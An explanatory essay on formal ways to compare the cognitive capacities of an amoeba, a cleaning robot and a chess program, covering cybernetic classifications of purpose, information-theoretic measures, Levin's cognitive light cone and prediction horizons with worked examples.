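# Formal measures for comparing the cognitive capacities of cells, robots and software

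## What does it take to compare a cell, a robot and a program?

Formal measures of cognitive capacity are meant to place very different agents on one scale. An agent, in this literature, is any system that senses, acts, and tends to bring about certain states despite disturbance. Its substrate is what it consists of or runs on, such as cytoplasm, motors or code. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), the developmental biologist Michael Levin proposed a scale based on how far an agent's goals reach in space and time. Other researchers measure information, control, success across many environments, or how much searching an agent saves. None of these measures has become the standard. *Cognition spaces* (2026), by Solé, Seoane and colleagues, including Levin, still reports no unified framework for comparing forms of cognition. Biologists and philosophers also dispute whether a cell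 has cognition at all.

Existing tests don't transfer between cells, robots and programs because each test assumes certain abilities and motives. An IQ test works on someone who can read the questions, mark the answers and care enough to try, which rules out an amoeba. A maze with a peanut at the end works on an animal that can walk and wants the peanut, which rules out a chess program. Even among humans, the wrong test can hide an ability. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) recall Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome and was thought to be in a vegetative state until someone noticed that she could spell out words by blinking. A test can also give a high score to something that lacks the ability it is meant to measure. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe wrote a small Perl program that scored relatively well on many IQ tests without anything that Dowe and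 Hernández-Orallo would call intelligence.

One proposal is to define a single abstract task and build a separate interface to it for each kind of agent. The interface may translate the task into smells, pictures or strings of characters, but it must not reveal part of the solution or hide part of the problem.

### Three agents

The soil amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* eats bacteria and finds them by chemotaxis, crawling along a chemical gradient. It follows the products of bacterial metabolism while food lasts. Once it starves, it follows a signalling molecule, cyclic AMP, toward other starving cells, according to *Pattern formation along signaling gradients driven by active droplet behavior*. The cell is large enough to detect a difference in signal between its two sides, while a bacterium such as *E. coli* is too small. The amoeba holds a heading for about nine minutes, according to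 *The Roles of Signaling in Cytoskeletal Changes, Random Movement, Direction-Sensing and Polarization*.

*Persistent pseudopod splitting is an effective chemotaxis strategy in shallow gradients* (Alonso, Kirkegaard and Endres, 2025) models how a cell picks its direction as a competition among twelve candidate protrusions for a limited pool of the protein actin. A protrusion whose tip meets a higher concentration of the attractant grows faster and takes actin from the rest, and the cell moves in the direction of the winning protrusion. In the simulations, the protrusion pointing up the gradient won quickly when the gradient was steep, but random fluctuations determined the winner when it was shallow.

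The robot cleans floors. It sweeps until its battery falls to 20 per cent, then follows an infrared beacon to its charger and stays docked until the battery is full.

The chess program has no body. It takes in a position, follows the legal continuations several moves ahead, scores the position at the end of each one, and plays the move that guarantees the best score however the opponent replies.

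### Feedback and goals

All three run some version of a feedback loop. The agent compares its present state with a set point, which is the state to reach or keep, acts to shrink the difference, and repeats until the difference is gone. Levin calls this a "test, operate, test, exit" loop. For the robot with a low battery, the set point is contact with the charger, and the angle between its heading and the beacon serves as the error. If it swings too far left, it turns right after the next reading. The chess program's loop includes the board, since each reply by the opponent creates a new position from which the program searches again.

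The amoeba is the awkward case because the model of Alonso and colleagues contains no stored target concentration, only tips that grow faster where there is more of the chemical. The loop appears as a tendency for the cell's next protrusions to favour the new direction of rising concentration when the source moves.

In control theory, a goal is the state that such a loop reaches or maintains. The word doesn't imply conscious intention, and Levin sets aside questions of consciousness for most of his paper.

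This way of talking about purpose goes back to Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to wartime work by Wiener and Bigelow on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where a plane would be by the time a shell arrived. Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed to study any object through its inputs and outputs alone, whatever its internal structure, and they sorted behaviour by a series of cuts:

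1. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone is passive.
2. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to some final condition. A target-seeking torpedo qualifies. A clock does not, because its movement heads for no particular end state.
3. Purposeful behaviour has feedback if signals from the goal correct it along the way. A frog's strike at a fly is too fast for that.
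4. Feedback behaviour is predictive if it extrapolates. A cat runs toward the place where the mouse is going to be, whereas an amoeba "merely follows the source to which it reacts".
5. Prediction comes in orders. The cat foresees one path, the mouse's. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee two, and shooting with a bow or a sling takes a higher order still.

The essay also explains that feedback alone doesn't guarantee success. If the corrections are too strong, each overshoot causes a larger one in the other direction, and a robot heading for its charger would swerve more and more widely from side to side. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with cerebellar disease, whose hands swing more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

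The later scales derive from the ranking by order of prediction, and Levin's ladder of purposiveness is a modified version of it. But the ranking is a poor way to compare the three agents. The amoeba and the robot both count as purposeful, with feedback, and non-predictive. The robot is non-predictive because its charger doesn't move, so it has nothing to extrapolate. The chess program is plainly predictive, but its order is unclear, because Rosenblueth and colleagues count the paths of moving objects, and a line of play ten moves deep isn't obviously a path. The classification of cells is also debatable. Levin treats the time delays in bacterial chemotaxis as a simple memory that allows some anticipation, which would make at least some single cells predictive.

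Rosenblueth and colleagues acknowledged that their definition of purposeful behaviour was "relatively vague" and their criteria heterogeneous. Their lasting contribution is the claim that one behavioural description covers both organisms and machines.

### The vocabulary of measurement

Later measures replace the boxes with numbers, and they share a few terms.

An agent's *policy* is the rule that turns what it has sensed so far into its next act, or into a probability for each possible act. An example is "If the battery is below 20 per cent, head for the beacon; otherwise sweep." The *environment* is everything outside the policy that receives the act and produces the agent's next input. For the chess program, this is the board, the rules and the opponent. For the robot, it is the floor, the furniture, the charger and the battery. The battery is included, even though it is inside the robot's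 casing, because the policy reads its charge level as an input.

*Entropy* is the amount of uncertainty about an outcome, in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of outcome $x$. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. White has 20 legal first moves in chess, so a program that chooses among them at random has an opening entropy of $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits. A program that always opens with the same move has an entropy of zero. The random program's higher entropy doesn't make it better at chess, so most measures use a second quantity.

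*Mutual information* is how many bits one variable tells you about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$$

This is the uncertainty about $X$ minus the uncertainty that remains once $Y$ is known. Suppose food is equally likely to lie in any of twelve directions around an amoeba, and the cell always heads in the right direction or one of the two next to it, with equal odds. The uncertainty about the food's direction is $\log_2 12$, or about 3.58 bits. An observer who sees only the heading has three candidates left, so $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, remain. The heading therefore carries 2 bits of information about the food's direction. *Information bounds on the accuracy of cell polarization* (2025) applies the same subtraction to yeast, equating the information a cell has about the direction of a gradient with the drop in entropy as the cell goes from unpolarized to polarized.

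Mutual information is useful for comparing unlike agents because, as *Bacterial chemotaxis* (2015) notes, it depends neither on the units of the original measurements nor on the details of the channel. Measurements of cyclic AMP in nanomoles and of an infrared sensor's output in volts can both give a value in bits. This value is also related to behaviour. Andrews and Iglesias (2007), in *An Information-Theoretic Characterization of the Optimal Gradient Sensing Response of Cells*, calculated the minimum mutual information between the gradient and a cell's internal signal needed to reach a given accuracy, and found that more accurate chemotaxis requires more information.

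An agent's score depends a good deal on where between sensing and behaviour it is measured. For bacteria, *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026) divides the rate of information in behaviour by the rate that arrives with the molecules, and gets values in reasonable agreement with a bound of about 1 per cent that Mattingly and colleagues had reported. The same bacterium would score very differently at its receptors than in its swimming.

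Measures also differ in what arithmetic they allow. An *ordinal* scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. The 1943 orders of prediction are ordinal, so we can't assume that the step from first to second equals the step from second to third. On an *interval* scale, differences have a fixed meaning but zero is arbitrary. In chess ratings, a 200-point gap predicts the same result anywhere on the scale, but a player rated 2400 is not twice as good as one rated 1200. A *ratio* scale has a true zero, so a robot that can find its charger from ten metres has twice the range of one that needs to be within five. Bits of mutual information form a ratio scale, where zero means independence. Four bits are twice as much information as two, but they may not amount to twice as much cognition.

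### Capacity and performance

The same agent can earn very different scores in different surroundings. The review *Systems Biology* gives an estimate by Fuller and colleagues of the information that a cell's occupied receptors carry about the direction of a gradient:

$$I \approx \frac{N K_D L\, p^2}{16\,(K_D + L)^2}$$

$N$ is the number of receptors, $L$ the background concentration, $K_D$ the concentration at which half the receptors are occupied, and $p$ the relative steepness of the gradient. Doubling the steepness quadruples the information. The information peaks at $L = K_D$ and falls at low concentrations, where nearly all the receptors are empty, and at high ones, where nearly all are full. $L$ and $p$ are properties of the dish, not the cell.

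One has to separate *performance*, what an agent did on some occasion, from *capacity*, what it could do. A common performance score for crawling cells is the chemotactic index, the average cosine of the angle between the cell's movement and the gradient. It is 1 for a cell that moves straight up the gradient and about 0 for a cell in a dish with no gradient, however good its sensing. *An Excitable Cortex and Memory Model Successfully Predicts New Pseudopod Dynamics* reports that the smallest difference in receptor occupancy across the cell that *Dictyostelium* can follow ranges from 1 to 16 per cent, depending on conditions. If capacity means the best the cell can do, the 1 per cent figure is the right measure of it. A chess program with a hundredth of a second per move, or a robot whose beacon is behind a sofa, will also do worse than it could.

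Dowe and Hernández-Orallo turn this into a definition. They take the agent's score under the most favourable test conditions:

$$S(a) = \max_{q \in Q}\ \lim_{t \to \infty} s(a, q, t)$$

In this simplified notation, $s(a, q, t)$ is the score of agent $a$ on a fixed class of tasks after testing for time $t$ under configuration $q$. Each configuration in the set $Q$ specifies a pace and a signal resolution. Pace alone can determine the result of a comparison when one agent takes minutes to change direction and another responds in milliseconds.

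Because the definition is a maximum, real tests tend to give too low a number. Testers can raise the estimate by finding a better configuration, but they generally can't show that no better one exists. A score of zero is especially hard to interpret, because the agent may lack the ability or the tester may have used the wrong interface. Tests can also give too high a number, because a very long search for the right conditions may train the agent and create the ability being measured.

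### Five demands on a common measure

A measure that could put the amoeba, the robot and the chess program side by side has to meet five demands.

1. It applies to any substrate. Its definition can mention inputs, outputs and outcomes, but not neurons or processor speeds. The chemotactic index fails here, since a chess program doesn't crawl anywhere.
2. It has a unit, so that the distance between two agents means something. Solé and colleagues place cells, organoids and other living constructs in a three-dimensional space of complexity, but only relative to one another, and they state that "the space is not metric".
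3. Someone can compute it, or at least estimate it from data that an experimenter could collect. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concede that a fully universal test, for every agent in the physical world and in reasonable time, is only a theoretical idea.
4. It comes with a rule for where the agent ends. Starving *Dictyostelium* cells relay pulses of cyclic AMP to one another, and about 100,000 of them gather as a result, as *Establishing functional giant Dictyostelium cells reveals front–rear polarity in intracellular signaling* describes. One cell and the whole aggregate may well get different scores. Solé and colleagues run into the same trouble with xenobots, constructs of living cells whose "system" arguably includes the experimenters and the design software.
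5. It does not build in the human case. IQ tests are the obvious offenders, but the bias can be as slight as a choice of display. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo show one exercise both as a raw character string and as a picture, with the same information in each, and say that humans would typically score much better on the picture.

The demands conflict. A definition broad enough to cover every substrate tends to be impossible to compute, and the easiest way to make it computable is to limit it to a few tasks, which humans will choose.

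## Can agents be compared by how far their goals reach?

In 2019, Levin proposed a scale that compares agents by the extent, in space and time, of the events they can take into account and try to change. He calls the boundary around those events the agent's cognitive light cone. A bacterium adjusting to the sugar around it has a much smaller cone than a person planning a reservoir. The comparison does not depend on what the agents are made of.

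Levin counts a collection of parts as one agent if the parts work together toward some goal state, so comparing goals is a natural way to compare agents. He doesn't claim this is the only useful definition. He treats talk of cognition in cells as a metaphor, worth keeping if it leads to better prediction and control in the laboratory than other metaphors do.

### Drawing the boundary

The vertical axis of Levin's diagram is time, with the past below the present and the future above it. The horizontal axis is distance from the agent in all three dimensions of space at once. To place an agent, one estimates how far away it can sense and act, how far back its memory goes and how far ahead it can anticipate, then draws a closed outline through those limits. Levin calls events outside the outline "mentally inaccessible to that system".

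The name comes from relativity, where an event's light cone contains everything that a light signal from it could reach and everything that could have sent a light signal to it. Levin's outline resembles this cone only loosely. A physicist's cone widens with distance from the present, since light has longer to travel, while Levin's outline narrows towards both past and future, like a spinning top. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), which Levin co-wrote, explains that it narrows because older memories are less reliable and longer predictions less accurate. The speed of light is also the same for everyone, while each agent's outline depends on its own sensors and effectors and the processing between them.

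Levin puts the tick at the small end, since it senses and acts on little beyond its immediate surroundings and has hardly any memory or foresight. A dog remembers a good deal and anticipates a little, but Levin thinks it is impossible to get one to care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks. He estimates that human memory spans about a hundred years and human foresight spans decades. Some human plans cover the whole planet, and people even worry about the eventual fate of the sun. He sets no upper limit and expects engineered agents to eventually exceed the human range.

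These placements are informal estimates. Levin cites no experiment for the dog, and it's hard to design one that would distinguish a dog that can't care about the next town from a dog that has never had a reason to. The gap between performance and capacity is widest here because the claim is about what an agent could *possibly* care about.

### One body, many agents

In Levin's scheme, the same matter can belong to several agents at once. A swarm, the animals in it, their organs, their cells and the chemical networks inside the cells each have their own boundary, and they may cooperate or compete.

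Levin's evidence is that groups of cells correct errors on a larger scale than any single cell does. A salamander's cells regrow an amputated limb and stop when it is complete, wherever the cut was. When experimenters move a tadpole's eyes and jaws to the wrong places, the organs take unusual paths to form a largely normal frog face. Newt kidney tubules are normally several cells around, but if experimenters make the cells enormous, a single cell bends around on itself to form a tubule of the same diameter. The length of a limb and the layout of a face aren't set points of any individual cell, so Levin attributes those goals to the tissue. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) describe a single cell's goals as spanning microns of space and minutes of memory and anticipation, whereas an axolotl's cells together restore whole organs.

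Levin proposes that cells join into a larger agent through electrical communication, much of it through gap junctions, which are channels that connect the insides of neighbouring cells. Doctor and colleagues give the example of an injury that makes calcium rise in one cell. The calcium spreads through the junctions, and nothing about it identifies the cell it came from. A neighbour therefore can't distinguish a trace of its own past from a trace of another cell's, and the group shares the information. Levin adds that too much sharing would be as bad as too little, because the cells would become uniform, with no specialised parts.

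Groups of cells can take on the same identity even when that identity is random. An early embryo has to establish which side is left and which is right. When experimenters disrupt the signals that determine this, each side becomes left or right at random, but all the cells on a side match, instead of forming the speckled mix that independent identities would produce.

How far a salamander's goals reach depends on whether the agent is the animal, the limb tissue or a cell, and Levin gives none of these levels priority. How an observer should choose among them is a separate problem.

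### Cancer as a shrinking boundary

Levin applies the scheme most fully to cancer. Cells in a healthy body exchange signals and help build and maintain organs. A cell that loses this contact can no longer register or influence distant events in the body. It goes back to behaving like a single-celled organism, multiplying and moving to wherever conditions are best. In Levin's terms, its boundary has shrunk in space from the body to the cell. It has also shrunk in time, because healthy cells carry out repairs that maintain a person for up to a century, while a tumour may kill its host, and so itself, within a year. He stresses that cancer cells are no more selfish than healthy ones, but work for a smaller self.

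This account predicts that cutting communication between cells can cause cancer and that restoring it can suppress cancer, whatever the state of the genes. Most of the experiments Levin cites change the voltage across cell membranes. Depolarising a cell reduces that voltage and hyperpolarising increases it.

- In genetically normal tadpoles, depolarising a particular population of cells was enough to make pigment cells behave like metastatic melanoma. Chance determined which tadpoles converted, but within a tadpole that did, all the pigment cells converted together.
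- Human oncogenes, which are genes that drive tumours, normally cause tumours in these experiments. Hyperpolarising the cells, either permanently or with light, prevented them.
- A plastic barrier between cells can induce a tumour, while the same plastic in powder form doesn't. The broken contact seems to matter more than the chemical.

I would not read more into them than this: voltage and contact affect whether tumours form, and an oncogene alone doesn't settle the matter.

 

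None of the experiments measured a boundary in metres or seconds. Levin notes that changes in resting voltage alter which genes a cell expresses, so a biologist could explain all these results without mentioning goals. To support the cone specifically, an experiment would have to show that a cell's reach predicts whether it turns cancerous better than its voltage does.

The idea that a cell's time horizon shrinks when it turns cancerous is also odd within Levin's own account. He says that the long time scale of repair belongs to the collective and not to the individual cells, many of which die long before the body does. If so, the cell never had a horizon of decades to lose. It was part of a large agent and is now a small one. A teratoma is an intermediate case. It is a tumour that may contain teeth, hair and muscle without being an embryo, and Levin places it somewhere between a cell and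 a whole organ.

### Three definitions and a thermostat

Levin's 2019 paper describes the boundary in three ways, and later papers that he co-wrote settle on the third.

1. The main text puts it at the most distant events that the system can measure and attempts to regulate.
2. The summary box describes a volume of space and time over which the agent can take measurements, exert influence and link separate events, as in learning.
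3. The main text also puts it at the edges of the agent's goal space. Doctor and colleagues adopt this version, and add that the scale of an agent's possible goals is not the same as the range of its senses or effectors. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024), in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, likewise speak of limits on the size of the goals that an agent can "represent and pursue".

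An imaginary thermostat shows how much the choice matters. It hangs in a house 10 metres across and switches on the boiler when the temperature falls below 20 °C. The house then takes half an hour to warm up. The thermostat keeps a log of every reading for ten years. It also logs readings from a sensor in a mountain hut 100 kilometres away, but only the reading in the house affects the boiler.

Under the first definition, the thermostat reaches 10 metres and half an hour. The hut doesn't count, because the thermostat measures its temperature but doesn't regulate it. The log doesn't count either, since nobody can regulate the past. A strict reading of this definition excludes memory, although memory takes up the lower half of Levin's diagram.

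Under the second definition, the size of a cone depends on how "and" is read. If an event must fall within the range of all three abilities (measuring, acting and linking events), the thermostat has no cone, because it never links one event to another. If the range of any one ability is enough, the thermostat's cone extends 100 kilometres and ten years, further than that of Levin's dog.

Under the third definition, the reach in space is again 10 metres, because the goal concerns one house. The reach in time depends on how one words the goal. Getting the house to 20 °C takes half an hour, but keeping it there continues for as long as the device works. Levin assigns body cells a horizon of decades because their repairs maintain the body for that long. By the same standard, a thermostat that lasts twenty years has a horizon of twenty years, even though it never anticipates anything.

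| What counts | Reach in space | Reach in time |
|---|---|---|
| Events it both measures and regulates | 10 m | half an hour |
| Measuring, acting and linking, all required | none | none |
| Measuring, acting or linking, any one enough | 100 km | ten years |
| Largest goal: get to 20 °C | 10 m | half an hour |
| Largest goal: stay at 20 °C | 10 m | twenty years |

One could tighten the third definition by counting only goals that the agent reliably achieves. The thermostat's goal would still count, except in a cold spell too severe for the boiler. The human cone would shrink a great deal. Pezzulo and Levin illustrate it with the goal of stabilising world food prices over the coming century, which nobody has reliably achieved.

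Suppose an engineer now programs the thermostat to search its log, and it finds that a sudden chill at the hut precedes a chill at the house by six hours. From then on, it starts the boiler early. The log is the same length and the sensor is the same distance away, but the stored readings now improve the thermostat's behaviour. Measures of memory and prediction in bits can reflect that difference, unlike the log's length in years.

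### How large is a cone?

Even with an agreed definition, someone would have to turn the cone's outline into a number, and Levin gives no formula for doing so. He writes of a "volume in space and time" in one place and of the "area" of the cone in another, and these two measures can rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

The following agents and figures are invented for illustration and come from none of Levin's papers. Agent A reaches 10 metres and 100 seconds. Agent B reaches 1 metre and 50,000 seconds, or about fourteen hours. Multiplying distance by time puts B far ahead:

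$$A: 10 \times 100 = 1{,}000 \qquad B: 1 \times 50{,}000 = 50{,}000$$

Cubing the distance first, to allow for three dimensions of space, puts A ahead:

$$A: 10^3 \times 100 = 100{,}000 \qquad B: 1^3 \times 50{,}000 = 50{,}000$$

More generally, if size is $d^n t$, where $d$ is distance, $t$ is time and $n$ is the number of spatial dimensions counted, A is larger when $10^n$ exceeds 500, that is, when $n$ is above about 2.7. For agents that crawl on a flat surface, $n$ is 2 and B is larger, by 50,000 to 10,000. The first formula fits Levin's diagram, where space has a single axis, and the second fits his description of a volume, but his account gives no reason to prefer either.

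It wouldn't help here to put space and time on one scale as physicists do, using the speed of light to convert seconds into metres. B's 50,000 seconds would become 15 billion kilometres, making the difference between a reach of one metre and ten negligible. The time axis also runs in two directions, so an agent with fourteen hours of memory and no foresight could get the same score as one with fourteen hours of foresight and no memory. Doctor and colleagues sketch such cases as "the historian" and "the futurist". They also allow a cone to consist of scattered clouds of points, which has no single radius.

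*Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences* (Shreesha and Levin, 2024) quantifies reach in simulated embryos. Each embryo is a 30-by-30 grid of two types of cell that have to rearrange themselves into a smiling face. A cell in the wrong place counts as stressed and moves by swapping places with other cells, but cells already in the right place block its way. In some embryos, a blocked cell can pass its stress signal to the cells in front of it, which then open a temporary channel. Populations with this stress sharing evolved to form the face by about generation 400. Populations without it hadn't done so by generation 1,000 and did worse than embryos whose cells couldn't move at all.

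Shreesha and Levin then compared one embryo of each mobile kind. At every stage of development, they recorded the greatest distance over which one cell changed another's future. With stress sharing, this radius of influence started at 30 and fell to zero at stage 85. Without it, the radius started at 5 and fell to zero at stage 10. The embryo with stress sharing reaches further in both space and time, so it ranks higher under either formula.

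However, the radius doesn't measure the size of a goal. Both embryos have the same target face on the same grid, so their cones would be equal under the third definition unless one counts only the goals each embryo can reach. The radius also drops to zero once the cells stop moving, whether the embryo has completed its face or is permanently stuck.

### Where does a chess program sit?

Metres and seconds are poor units for measuring how far a chess program's goals reach. If the program plays over a satellite link instead of on a single laptop, its physical reach grows by thousands of kilometres, but its moves stay the same. Its reach in time is just as arbitrary, because looking twelve moves ahead covers a few minutes in a fast game and several months in a correspondence game.

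Levin's side replies that goals may lie in spaces other than physical space. In *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, Fields and Levin (2022) define a space as a collection of states with some notion of similarity or distance between them. The states may be positions in a room, patterns of gene expression, physiological conditions or body shapes. In their sense, a system behaves intelligently if it navigates such a space competently.

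Fields and Levin give the example of a flatworm in barium, which blocks the potassium channels that the worm's nerve cells depend on. The worm's head rapidly degenerates, and the remaining tail, still in the barium, then grows a new head that tolerates it. The new head differs from a normal one in the activity of only a handful of genes. Flatworms don't encounter barium in the wild, and their cells don't turn over fast enough to find the solution by random variation and selection. Fields and Levin describe the recovery as a search through the space of possible gene expression patterns, during which the worm hardly moves in physical space. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how the worm carries out this search.

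Doctor and colleagues apply the diagram to chess by making each point a board position. They draw two cones. The physical cone contains the positions that the rules allow a player to reach from the present one. What they call the Care cone contains the positions that matter to the player, such as a checkmate. A legal position too many moves ahead for the player to calculate lies only in the physical cone. A player who has lost both rooks but still hopes to mate with them cares about a position outside the physical cone.

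This gives the chess program a place, but in a different diagram from the amoeba's, because moves, metres and numbers of genes have no common unit. Even within chess, the number of moves between two positions isn't an ordinary distance. Pawns can't go backwards and captured pieces don't return, so a position reached in one move may have no way back to the one before it.

Fields and Levin offer a general way to define the distance between states, using all the variables through which an agent and its environment exchange information. If there are $n$ variables with $m$ possible values each, they assign a separate dimension to each of the $N = nm$ variable-value pairs and use the ordinary Euclidean distance between vectors. Taken literally, this puts two states that differ in $k$ variables $\sqrt{2k}$ apart. For a thermostat set to 20 °C, readings of 19 °C and 0 °C are then equally far from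 the goal, because each differs from it in one variable. The distance applies to any agent, but it doesn't reflect the size of the temperature difference.

How far an agent's goals reach is also different from how skillfully it pursues them. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* describes a dog separated by a fence from something it wants. The dog could get it by going around the fence, but would first have to move away from it. A dog that does this navigates better than one that stays pressed against the fence, even though the goal is equally far away for both. Measures of search efficiency address this kind of difference in skill.

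The observer chooses the space, and Fields and Levin accept that different observers may choose different spaces that work equally well. An observer can easily miss an ability in an unfamiliar space. *Bioelectric networks* compares estimating another system's intelligence to taking an IQ test, and suggests that people would readily recognize the intelligence of their livers and kidneys if they could taste their own blood chemistry.

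An agent can't reliably report how far its own goals reach. Fields and colleagues argue from general assumptions about physical interaction that no finite system can fully determine its own powers of observation, because describing a measuring apparatus takes more bits than the apparatus can read. They conclude that a system's cone can be assessed better by its environment than by the system itself. But their theorem also rules out a complete account of the system's input-output behaviour by any outside observer, so the environment's assessment may still be inaccurate.

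### Infinite care and many dimensions

Doctor and colleagues take the goal-based definition furthest. They define stress as the gap between an agent's current state and its optimal state, care as concern for relieving one's own or another's stress, and intelligence as the capacity to identify stress and relieve it. Their main example is the Bodhisattva vow, a Buddhist commitment to attain awakening for the sake of all sentient beings throughout space and time. Someone who takes the vow has an infinite Care cone, but their physical cone stays the same size as any other human's.

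This measure has an obvious weakness, because a person can get an infinite score by making a promise. Doctor and colleagues concede that someone who takes the vow is unlikely to notice any change in their functional boundaries and will in many ways go on as before. Elsewhere, the same paper equates what an agent cares about with what it spends energy trying to achieve despite disturbances, which provides a stricter test. Under that test, the vow counts only to the extent that it changes what the person does.

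"Biology, Buddhism, and AI: Care as the Driver of Intelligence" does not rank agents by the size of their concerns alone. It compares the Bodhisattva with Māra, a devil in Buddhist scripture, whom it imagines as intent on preventing the awakening of every being everywhere. Māra's concern is as unlimited as the Bodhisattva's, but the paper ranks the Bodhisattva higher, on the grounds that transforming the world takes more measurement and modification than keeping it as it is. The paper's account of infinity is also unsettled. It gives a perfect chess player a Care cone that covers every possible board, but it also states that goals cease to exist once the Care cone extends over the whole space.

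Pezzulo and Levin call the version of the cone with two axes a useful approximation and the cone itself a "multidimensional construct". Besides spatial range, memory and anticipation, its dimensions include the size and complexity of the agent's goals, the variety of ways it can reach them, the structure of the problem spaces it works in, and the range of outcomes or other beings it takes into account. An agent may do well on some of these and badly on others. In their example, a honey bee may navigate over a relatively large area but have little temporal depth.

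That is a more believable description of a bee, but it makes the comparison harder. Pezzulo and Levin also describe the cone as the size of the largest goal a system can pursue, so goal size is both the whole measure and one of its parts. They don't say how to weigh the dimensions against each other, and they don't give units for most of the dimensions.

In 2019 Levin called the scheme "semi-quantitative" and wrote that "much more work is needed" before people who study animal behaviour, AI or artificial life could apply it directly. He suggested starting with behavioural data from real organisms, existing AI agents, tumours and single cancer cells. In 2022 Doctor and colleagues drew cones for a tick, a human and a Bodhisattva, but these were still illustrations.

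## How can memory and prediction be measured across agents?

Memory and prediction can both be measured in bits for any agent that has an internal state, meaning whatever the agent carries from one moment to the next. Memory is how much information the state gives about past inputs, and prediction is how much it gives about future inputs. A thermostat's log, for example, can be scored on both. A cell's internal state is its chemistry, a robot's is its map and battery reading, and a program's is the contents of its memory.

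With $S_t$ for the internal state at time $t$ and $X_t$ for the input, the scores at a time gap of $k$ are

$$M(k) = I(X_{t-k};S_t) \qquad P(k) = I(S_t;X_{t+k})$$

$M(k)$ is memory and $P(k)$ is predictive information. The prediction horizon is the longest gap $k$ at which $P(k)$ is still above a threshold the experimenter chooses. The experimenter estimates $P(k)$ by recording the state and the later input many times and counting how often they occur together. A chess program that searches twelve moves ahead may have a short prediction horizon, because $P(k)$ depends on the replies its opponent actually makes.

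The term "predictive information" comes from Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*. They defined it for a series of events, with no agent involved, as the information that a stretch of the past of length $T$ gives about a stretch of the future of length $T'$:

$$I_{pred}(T,T') = H(T) + H(T') - H(T+T')$$

Here $H(T)$ is the entropy of a stretch of length $T$. Predictive information matters because acting takes time. What an organism senses now can help only if it bears on the state of the world when the organism's action takes effect. Predictive information grows more slowly than the length of the record, so most of what an organism senses over a long period has no predictive value.

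Their quantity describes the world, but it also limits how much any agent that only observes can know about the future. If an agent's inputs are its only source of information, its internal state can't contain more information about the future than those inputs do.

### A world that flips

Imagine a world with two states, food on the left and food on the right. At each step the food changes sides with probability $p = 0.1$. The agent sees where the food is, stores that one bit, and overwrites it at the next step. The probability that the food is on the other side $k$ steps later is

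$$q_k = \frac{1-(1-2p)^k}{2}$$

Both sides are equally likely overall, so the agent starts with one bit of uncertainty about any future step. Its stored bit reduces that uncertainty to the entropy of an event with probability $q_k$, and $P(k)$ is the size of that reduction.

| Steps ahead | Chance the food has changed sides | Predictive information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.53 bits |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.08 bits |
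| 9 | 0.43 | 0.013 bits |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.008 bits |

With a threshold of 0.01 bits, the horizon is 9 steps. With a threshold of 0.1 bits it is only 4.

If the food instead changes sides with probability 0.01, the horizon at the 0.01-bit threshold becomes about 105 steps, although the agent is the same and still stores one bit. A prediction horizon therefore depends on both the agent and its world, so comparing horizons from different worlds doesn't show which agent is better at predicting.

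The memory scores in this example equal the predictive ones because this world has the same statistics backwards as forwards. Bialek and colleagues point out a similar symmetry for any series with stable statistics. The stored bit carries 0.53 bits about the previous step, even though the agent has overwritten its record of that step. $M(k)$ therefore includes what an observer could infer about the past from the agent's state, as well as what the agent has recorded.

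Adding up the scores for different gaps would also be a mistake, because the scores overlap. Information about where the food will be at the next step includes most of what the agent could know about the step after. The first five values of $P(k)$ sum to about 1.25 bits, which is more than the agent can store.

Dividing an agent's score by the ceiling gives a measure that is closer to a property of the agent. The agent above reaches the ceiling in both worlds, because older observations would add nothing to the current one. Suppose a second agent misreads the food's position one time in ten. One step ahead, it has 0.32 of the available 0.53 bits in the fast world (60 per cent) and 0.51 of 0.92 bits in the slow one (55 per cent). The percentage hardly changes between the worlds, while the horizon grows almost twelvefold, from 8 steps to 94. But calculating the ceiling requires knowing the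 world's statistics, which is easy for an invented world and hard for a natural one such as a pond.

Both example agents could ignore the distant past because the flip rate was fixed and their task was simple. An agent that has to learn the flip rate benefits from a longer record. Bialek and colleagues show that when a series has a finite number of unknown parameters, its predictive information keeps growing with the logarithm of the observation time.

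Predictive information is harder to interpret when an agent's actions affect what it senses. A robot that picks at random which of four rooms to clean next has two bits of information about which room its camera will show, but that information comes from its own choice rather than from predicting its surroundings. Empowerment measures this kind of influence directly, as information that passes from actions to later sensor readings. A good thermostat, by contrast, has predictive information close to zero because it keeps the temperature so steady that little uncertainty remains about the next reading. An experimenter can avoid both effects by feeding the agent a recorded signal that its actions can't alter, but this means testing it under unnatural conditions.

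### Seconds, cycles or lifetimes

The formulas count steps, and someone has to decide how long a step lasts. Nine steps might be nine milliseconds or nine days.

Measuring the prediction horizon in seconds puts every agent on the same clock, but it favours agents in slow surroundings, as the flipping world shows. Counting decision cycles is fairer to software. A chess program on a computer twice as fast looks the same number of moves ahead in half the time, and its horizon in cycles doesn't change. But it's not clear what counts as a cycle for a cell. *Dictyostelium* puts out a new protrusion roughly every 15 seconds, while the chemistry underneath changes much faster. Researchers can make the horizon as large as they like by choosing a short enough cycle.

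Lifetime is a suitable unit for measuring how far ahead an animal predicts, since a week is a much larger share of an insect's life than of a tortoise's. The unit doesn't work for programs, because people can pause, copy and restart them. It is also hard to apply to an amoeba, whose life as an individual ends when it divides in two.

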